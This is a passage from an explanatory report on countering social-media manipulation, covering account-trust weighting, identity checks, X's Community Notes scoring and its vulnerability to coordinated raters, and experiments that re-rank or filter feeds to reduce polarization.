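Attackers could respond by leaving their posts up, but account owners and other users would then be more likely to notice them. AI could make these posts look ordinary, so platforms would still need a way to deal with fake posts that stay up.

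One option is to give less weight to accounts that the platform has little reason to trust. Suppose 10,000 posts mention a topic, 2,000 of them from established accounts and 8,000 from untrusted ones. If each untrusted mention counts as one tenth, the total is:

2,000 + (8,000 × 0.1) = 2,800

A similar topic with 3,000 mentions from established accounts would now rank higher. An operator would need another 72,000 untrusted mentions to get the count back to 10,000.

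The platform would also count 2,800 if the 8,000 posts came from real people who had just joined, such as residents of a flooded town asking for help. Anonymous users would lose influence too if the platform trusted accounts more when their owners supplied a phone number or an identity document. Unlike suspended users, these users might never learn that they had something to appeal, because their posts would stay visible and only the count would change.

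How a platform decides which accounts to trust matters as much as the weight it gives the others. If it trusted every account more than a year old, and 65% of the 8,000 fake mentions came from such accounts, those 5,200 mentions would count in full. The other 2,800, at a tenth of full weight, would count as 280, and the 2,000 genuine mentions would bring the total to 7,480. The rule would cut the weight of real newcomers' mentions by 90%, but the total weight of this operator's mentions by only about a third. The 65% comes from Turkish accounts that Twitter had not removed, so the share among all attacking accounts may differ. Elmas suspects that Twitter's filter against new accounts led the attackers to use older ones.

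A platform could also judge accounts by how they behave together. For example, it could count accounts as one source if they repeatedly promote the same phrases within the same minute. Such a rule would be hard to avoid by waiting a year, but it would also reduce the weight of the nurses' union and of any fan club that posts at an agreed time, even though those people hide nothing. Whether a trending list should count 2,000 organized supporters as 2,000 people depends on what the list is for.

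### Checking that an account belongs to a person

A platform could count only one account per verified person. It could ask for an identity document, or accept a digital credential from another organization confirming that the user is a real person who hasn't already registered. A well-designed credential would not reveal the user's name to the platform. Either check would make it much harder for one operator to run a thousand AI personas.

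Neither would stop people from renting out their accounts or losing control of them. The real owners of the hacked Turkish accounts could have passed an identity check at registration, and so could Romania's paid influencers. A platform could check identity again before each post, but few people would put up with that.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments. In 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of two popular online services, which showed the danger of storing so much personal information. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, partly because there was no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts.

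Some of the manipulators' targets are among the people with the most to lose from identity checks. Linvill told Tang that Spamouflage is bad at imitating Americans but more effective at suppressing information, and that its accounts often harass members of the Chinese diaspora. A critic of the Chinese government who posts anonymously may stop posting if a platform starts collecting identity documents, even if it promises to keep them secret.

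X's location labels are a milder measure, but they don't show that an account belongs to a person. Fortune (2025) reports that the location could be wrong for users who created their accounts while travelling or used a VPN, which hides where someone connects from.

### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from politics

X also lets volunteers add corrections to misleading posts through a system called Community Notes. Other volunteers rate each proposed note, and X shows it to everyone only if it scores well enough. Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems.

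A note addresses what a post claims, whoever posted it. Notes would have done little against the Chinese data-centre accounts, which mostly linked to news reports and weren't accused by X of making false claims. Notes can help when a fake network spreads an invented story, but they don't remove the network's likes or views from any count.

The scoring rule has to cope with a familiar problem, since one political side can recruit many raters. Each rater calls a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's software then looks for the numbers that best fit all the ratings under this formula:

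predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates raters' viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, not from stated politics, so people who usually agree with each other get similar numbers. The resulting scale often resembles a political one, but it doesn't have to. Under the main rule, X publishes a note if its general helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

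Suppose the overall average is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and raters have a viewpoint of −1 on the left or +1 on the right. Everyone on the left calls a note helpful, and everyone on the right calls it unhelpful. A general helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of −0.5 fit these ratings exactly:

left: 0.4 + 0.1 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1

right: 0.4 + 0.1 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

If 900 of the 1,000 raters are on the left, 90% of the ratings are favourable, but the same two numbers still fit, so X doesn't publish the note. If 90% of the raters on each side call another note helpful, its viewpoint is zero and its general helpfulness is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is enough for X to publish it. Favouring content that people on opposing sides both value, as X does here, is called bridging.

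The real calculation also lowers the score of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the effect is roughly the same as adding nine ratings with no support to every note:

general helpfulness = average support × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

Average support here means the part of the ratings not explained by the raters' generosity and viewpoints. With an average support of 0.5, the second note would score only 0.26 after ten ratings and would need 36 to reach 0.40. This stops a handful of friends from publishing a note, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only on general helpfulness. About a third had enough average support and only needed more ratings. Among the older notes in that third, 44% got no ratings from established raters after their first day.

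### How much notes reduce the spread of false posts

X published 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 Community Notes that volunteers and AI tools wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours for notes published between 2021 and January 2025. X has since added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so the delay may now be shorter.

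Laprevotte cites studies which found that notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, and others which found that about 80% of a post's engagement happened before its note appeared. If the reduction applies only to the remaining fifth, a note prevents about 9% to 12% of a post's total spread. That applies only to posts that get a note, and between 2021 and January 2025, X rated a note helpful on 13.55% of the posts for which someone had proposed one. If those posts were as popular as the rest, notes prevented between 1% and 2% of the spread of all posts with a proposed note.

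This estimate is rough, and some of the posts probably didn't need correcting. Truong and colleagues also report only weak agreement among researchers about how notes affect a post's spread, especially in its early hours. Notes may help in ways that reshare counts don't measure, for instance if readers trust a correction more because it explains what is wrong.

An invented story is harder to correct than a single false post. Most discussion of Storm-1516's stories about Zelenskyy took place in the first week, so a note that took 26 hours to appear could still reach readers for most of that time. But many users presumably repeated the stories in their own words, and a note on one post doesn't automatically correct the others. X can show a note on other posts with the same picture or video, which should help more against a faked clip than against a rumour.

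### Coordinated raters

Since X publishes so few notes, someone who wants to protect a false post may only need to keep its note from being published. Truong and colleagues tested this by running X's published algorithm on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters. Even when all the raters were honest, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be helpful, it published only unhelpful notes.

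The algorithm normally removes raters who often disagree with the final outcome. When dishonest raters made up more than 12% of all raters, they changed the outcomes so much that this filter no longer caught them. The researchers also simulated raters who targeted only one side's notes, and found that a group making up between 5% and 20% of all raters could suppress those notes.

X has about 1.5 million raters, so it would be hard to gain such a share of them. A campaign against one note needs far fewer raters, since half of the notes that X publishes have 57 ratings or fewer. The simulation also left out some of X's other safeguards, so 12% is not a reliable threshold for the live system.

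*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers and X's own Community Notes team, found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could also create enough false support to push some weaker notes over the publication threshold. The study tested only the central part of the algorithm, and X has since added protections against this.

Making notes easier to publish would help counter suppression but increase the risk of false support. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of at least five notes X has already published. The measures include support from each side and the number of raters on each side. Applied to past data alongside X's existing rule, the proposed rule would have added 35,945 notes. Of the notes that both rules published, the new rule would have published half at least 0.9 hours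 earlier. Volunteers whom X had asked to rate randomly chosen notes rated the added notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for all the notes X published.

In tests of manipulation, the combined rules let one established account block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's rule alone. But they let five established accounts get 17.7% of their targeted notes published, up from 4.0%. Five is few compared with the several hundred accounts the Turkish attackers used to create a single trend, although each would first need a history of rating notes.

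## Can re-ranking feeds improve what people see?

Even a feed free of fake likes can be full of posts that set people against each other. Community Notes are little help with these posts, since a post can be hostile without being false. Re-ranking deals with them directly by changing the order or selection of posts after the platform has ranked them. Researchers have tested it on thousands of people without the platforms' help.

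### Re-ranking inside the browser

When somebody opens X on a computer, X's server sends the browser a list of posts. A browser extension can intercept this list and pass it to the researchers' server. Software there, often a language model, scores each post and sends back a new order, which the browser uses to display the feed. This takes a second or more, so researchers also delay the feeds they leave unchanged. Otherwise the delay could cause a difference between the groups.

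An extension can re-rank only the posts that X sends. Some research teams get around this by collecting posts elsewhere and inserting them into the feed. The extensions also don't work in phone apps, where most social media use takes place.

### Hostile posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) tested whether hostile political posts affect how people feel about the other party. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X with the extension for ten days. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of participants'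 feeds before the researchers changed anything.

Everyone saw their normal feed for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and inserted extra ones into the feeds of another. Each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed. The first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its comparison group, and the second saw 23% more.

Participants rated the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after the experiment. Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost zero or nearly twice the estimate. But the two results came from separate experiments and both matched the researchers' predictions, so chance would have to explain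 each one separately. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Participants also felt about four or five points out of 100 less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, and angrier and sadder by a similar amount while reading the hostile one. These differences didn't show up clearly in a survey the day after the experiment ended, which was also too early to measure how long the warmer feelings lasted. The researchers had chosen people whose feeds contained at least 5% political content and told them to use X every day, so the effect on someone who mainly follows football is probably smaller.

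### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five new rankings or to a control group with unchanged feeds. Three of the rankings came from a competition with expert judges, and the organizers chose the other two. Jigsaw, a Google unit, made the software behind those two and helped fund that part of the study.

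The first, called Uprank Bridging, moved constructive posts and comments up. Software estimated how far each one contained reasoning, a personal story, shared interests, compassion, respect or curiosity, and averaged the results. The second, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points for undesirable qualities:

score = constructive qualities − ½ × divisive persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Divisive persuasion includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, while toxicity includes insults and threats. Suppose a nurse's furious post about a pay cut gets 0.4 for constructive qualities, 0.4 for divisive persuasion and 0.3 for toxicity. It scores 0.4 under the first ranking but only 0.05 under the second, which subtracts half of each of the other two scores (0.4 − 0.2 − 0.15). A mild gardening post with 0.3 for constructive qualities and zero for the other two scores 0.3 under both,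 so the second ranking puts it above the nurse's post. Both rankings moved posts by about 30% of the list on average, or 15 places in a list of 50.

The other three rankings brought in new posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict what people expect of each party, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable and engaging. This is a form of bridging, but it relies on a model's predictions, whereas Community Notes uses ratings from real people. The team didn't systematically check the predictions' accuracy.

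Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating organizations considered reliable. Half of the posts came from moderate outlets and a quarter each from left-leaning and right-leaning ones. The added posts made up at most 15% of what a person saw in a day, and the software chose topics similar to those already in the person's feed.

### What the new rankings changed

The table shows the differences from the control group. The first three columns are in standard deviations and the last is in minutes a day. A dagger marks differences that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if the ranking had no effect.

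| Ranking | Affective polarization | User experience | News knowledge | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.028 | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.019 | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 | −0.51† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.089 | +0.19 |
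| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.024 | +0.32† |

Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations overall. People's ratings of the two parties on the 100-degree scale differed by about 40 degrees on average, and this gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States. The 1.5-degree change is less certain than the change in the overall index, because chance alone would produce a change that large about 6% of the time.

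They also compare the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party only. The 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, and about half of it seems to come from people feeling less warm towards their own.

The study had ten main outcomes. If the rankings had affected none of them, and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still have been a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant result at the 5% level. The results for all five rankings point towards less polarization, but the rankings share a control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The earlier trial on X is better evidence because it used different participants.

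According to the paper, the rankings increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day and reduced it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. Participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site on their computers, so these are changes of roughly 11%, 7% and 11%. But these figures are almost identical to those for the two Uprank rankings combined. A simple average of all five rankings' separate results gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X, and Diverse Approval cut time there by half a minute. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a platform can make its feed less polarizing without losing much of its users' time, but weaker evidence that users will stay longer.

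#### More news, but no more knowledge

X's algorithm more than halved the share of news in people's feeds in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, so one possible remedy is to put news back. Add News did this and had the largest estimated effect on polarization, although the trial was too small to show that it worked better than the others. Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. In each survey, participants saw five recent political headlines, some of which the researchers had made false, and said which were true. The Add News group did slightly worse than the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but an improvement of more than about 0.04 standard deviations is unlikely.

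One possible reason is that the software matched the added posts to each person's interests, while the questions were about the main political stories. Many participants may also have heard those stories elsewhere.

Add News users also reported a worse experience in a survey that asked whether they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen content they considered bad for the world. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that reading more about the other side may simply be unpleasant, and acknowledges that the rankings were hardly tested on users beforehand. There was no clear change in well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence, but general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

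#### Who remained in the experiment

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and answered a survey, but only 3,739 completed the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates whichever ranking they had, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. Those who stayed may still differ from ordinary users, for example by being more patient with an unfamiliar feed. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

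Everyone in the study did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Their phones still showed the platforms' own feeds, which probably diluted the effect. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the new rankings began, the estimated fall in polarization was only 0.015 standard deviations and could be due to chance. The overall result may therefore depend largely on X.

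Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking, because it would then work on phones and because politicians and journalists might write more constructively to rank well. The first reason is convincing, but the second is less so because writers can also learn to imitate the qualities the ranking rewards.

### When hiding toxic posts makes people lonelier

A platform could go further and hide toxic posts altogether. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested this on Facebook, X and Reddit in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper. Their browser extension hid posts and comments that a classifier predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic. This cut the toxic share of what people saw from almost 8% to nearly zero.

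After six weeks, people with the filter had more symptoms of anxiety and depression than people without it, by 0.15 standard deviations. At the start, 31% of the 664 people in the main analysis had at least moderate symptoms of either, and the filter raised this share by 12 percentage points relative to the control group. For half of the control group, the extension hid random posts instead of toxic ones. This had no effect on symptoms, so the harm probably didn't come from hiding posts in general.

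Loneliness may explain the result. It rose by 0.34 standard deviations, though fewer people answered the loneliness questions because the researchers added them partway through the study. The researchers suggest that even a quarrel shows people that others are present and care about the same things. Of the toxic political posts the filter hid, most of those with a clear leaning were on the user's own side. Symptoms rose among heavy users of Facebook and X but hardly changed among heavy users of Reddit, where people gather around topics more than around friends.

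The main analysis includes fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and the finding needs to be replicated. It also seems to conflict with the other two trials. Moving toxic posts down had no measurable effect on well-being in the five-ranking experiment, and people in the ten-day trial felt less angry and sad while reading a calmer feed. These results are compatible if hiding a friend's angry post does more harm than moving it down, or if people feel better while reading but lonelier after several weeks. The studies also used different questionnaires, so they can't yet show which explanation is right.

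Reducing hate speech online can also prevent hate crimes, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues don't conclude that moderation is harmful overall. They suggest labelling toxic posts so that users can decide whether to open them, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions.

### Feeds that users choose

European law gives people a right to a feed without profiling, but the platform still designs that feed. On Bluesky, a platform similar to X, anyone can design and share a feed, and users can pin the ones they like and swipe between them. As *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the computer that runs the feed, and that computer returns a ranked list of posts. The feed in that study shows posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows, newest first.

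Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 such feeds. They estimated each feed's subscribers from the number of users who had liked it. By that measure, only 49,069 feeds had any subscribers, at least half of those had three or fewer, and 121 had more than 1,000. The 24 feed creators they interviewed were mostly unpaid hobbyists, and nearly all selected posts by keyword. Some were more selective. For example, one of Bluesky's largest news feeds accepts posts only from news organizations its creator has checked. Its advertisements brought in $2,000 to $3,000 in a year.

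Bluesky's own Discover feed has an advantage over custom feeds because the company can see what people click on and view, though it has started sharing such data with feed developers. Custom feeds can be cheap to run. Willison (2026) describes For You, a personalized feed that runs on a server in its creator's living room for $30 a month. The creator estimates that it could serve all of Bluesky's roughly one million daily users if its algorithm needed little enough computation. For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky, so even when users could choose almost any kind of feed, the most popular choice resembled what large platforms already offer.

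Many people also find it hard to describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed an interview that helps users notice what their descriptions leave out. Participants preferred the resulting Bluesky feeds to those based on descriptions they had written alone. Bluesky's new app Attie lets people request a feed in ordinary language, according to *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*. Such tools may give people feeds they like better, but those feeds won't necessarily leave them better informed or less hostile.

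### Polite posts from fake accounts

None of the three browser trials measured contact with fake accounts as a main outcome. A calmer feed may be just as manipulated, because the people running fake accounts can write politely. If a fake account posted a gentle, invented story about being turned away from a polling station, it might get 0.7 for constructive qualities, 0.1 for divisive persuasion and zero for toxicity, which gives a score of 0.65. The ranking would put it far above the real nurse's furious but genuine complaint, which scored 0.05. AI can produce any number of such invented stories.

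Re-ranking in the browser also starts from a selection that may already be manipulated. If bought likes put a post among the 50 that X sends, the extension can move it down but can't restore the genuine post it displaced. Manipulators would find it harder to get their posts into those that Add News inserts, because these come from a fixed list of outlets. But Add News didn't change the rest of the feed, and its list excludes honest new outlets.

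A platform could base bridging on real reactions, which are harder to fake than a polite tone. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reports that X began a pilot in June 2025 to identify posts liked by people who usually disagree. When a post's early likes suggested such agreement, selected users rated it and gave more detailed feedback. X said the ratings wouldn't affect a post's reach but might later help spotlight some posts, according to Social Media Today. None of the main weights X published in August 2026 rewards agreement between opponents.

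Operators can fake that kind of agreement too. Selvam and colleagues describe how this could work in Community Notes. Some accounts first rate many existing notes as a left-wing user would, while others rate them as a right-wing user would. Then they all support the same note, which looks like agreement between opponents. In a simulation, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes covered most of the range of viewpoints. The same trick would probably be easier in a feed if ordinary likes were enough to establish an account's viewpoint. An AI persona with a consistent political identity would be well suited to it. Laprevotte points out that there is no formal account of what bridging guarantees, so its resistance to such tricks has to be tested.

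Anyone can get a post into one of Bluesky's keyword feeds by using the right word, a weakness these feeds share with search pages that show the newest posts first. One creator told Zhou and colleagues about accounts that try to sell products by adding the ten most popular hashtags to every post. An operator would have to enter many separate feeds to reach as many people as a single trending list does. But many of these feeds are defended mainly by a volunteer who keeps a list of blocked accounts in their spare time.

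### Who should define a better feed?

Researchers defined "better" in all three browser trials. Piccardi and colleagues took their eight attitudes from earlier research and regard them as threats to democracy whichever party expresses them. But some of these attitudes are hard to judge without taking sides. To classify a post as supporting an undemocratic candidate or judging facts in a biased way, the language model has to rely on assumptions about the candidate and the facts. It might also classify an angry warning that a politician plans to ignore an election result as hostile, even if the warning is true.

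Stray and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. That is a reasonable aim, but their first two rankings are based on how people argue, not on whether they are right, so they would put a calm defence of an injustice above a furious complaint about it.

Letting users decide how their feeds are ranked avoids imposing one group's values on everyone. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a way to re-rank a person's X feed by values that person chooses. But people may choose feeds that they like and that are worse for public debate. Milli and colleagues' experimental feed, for example, may have created echo chambers. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, the two rankings that most clearly worsened users' experience, were designed to show people things they might not have chosen, and many users would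 probably turn them off.

A company could instead make such a ranking the default, which would reach far more people but give the company even more influence over politics. Governments also have their own reasons to favour some posts, as China's rules on "mainstream" content show. Several competing feeds would limit the damage from any one bad definition. According to Prosocial Ranking Challenge, members of its team are building open-source software that would let Bluesky users choose or create feeds like those it tested.

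Competition helps only if people can find out what each feed favours. *Polarization by Default* (2026) gives a language model 100 posts, asks it to recommend ten, and compares those ten with the whole set. An auditor could run the same test on a language-model feed advertised as neutral, and add polite posts from known fake accounts to see how many it recommends.
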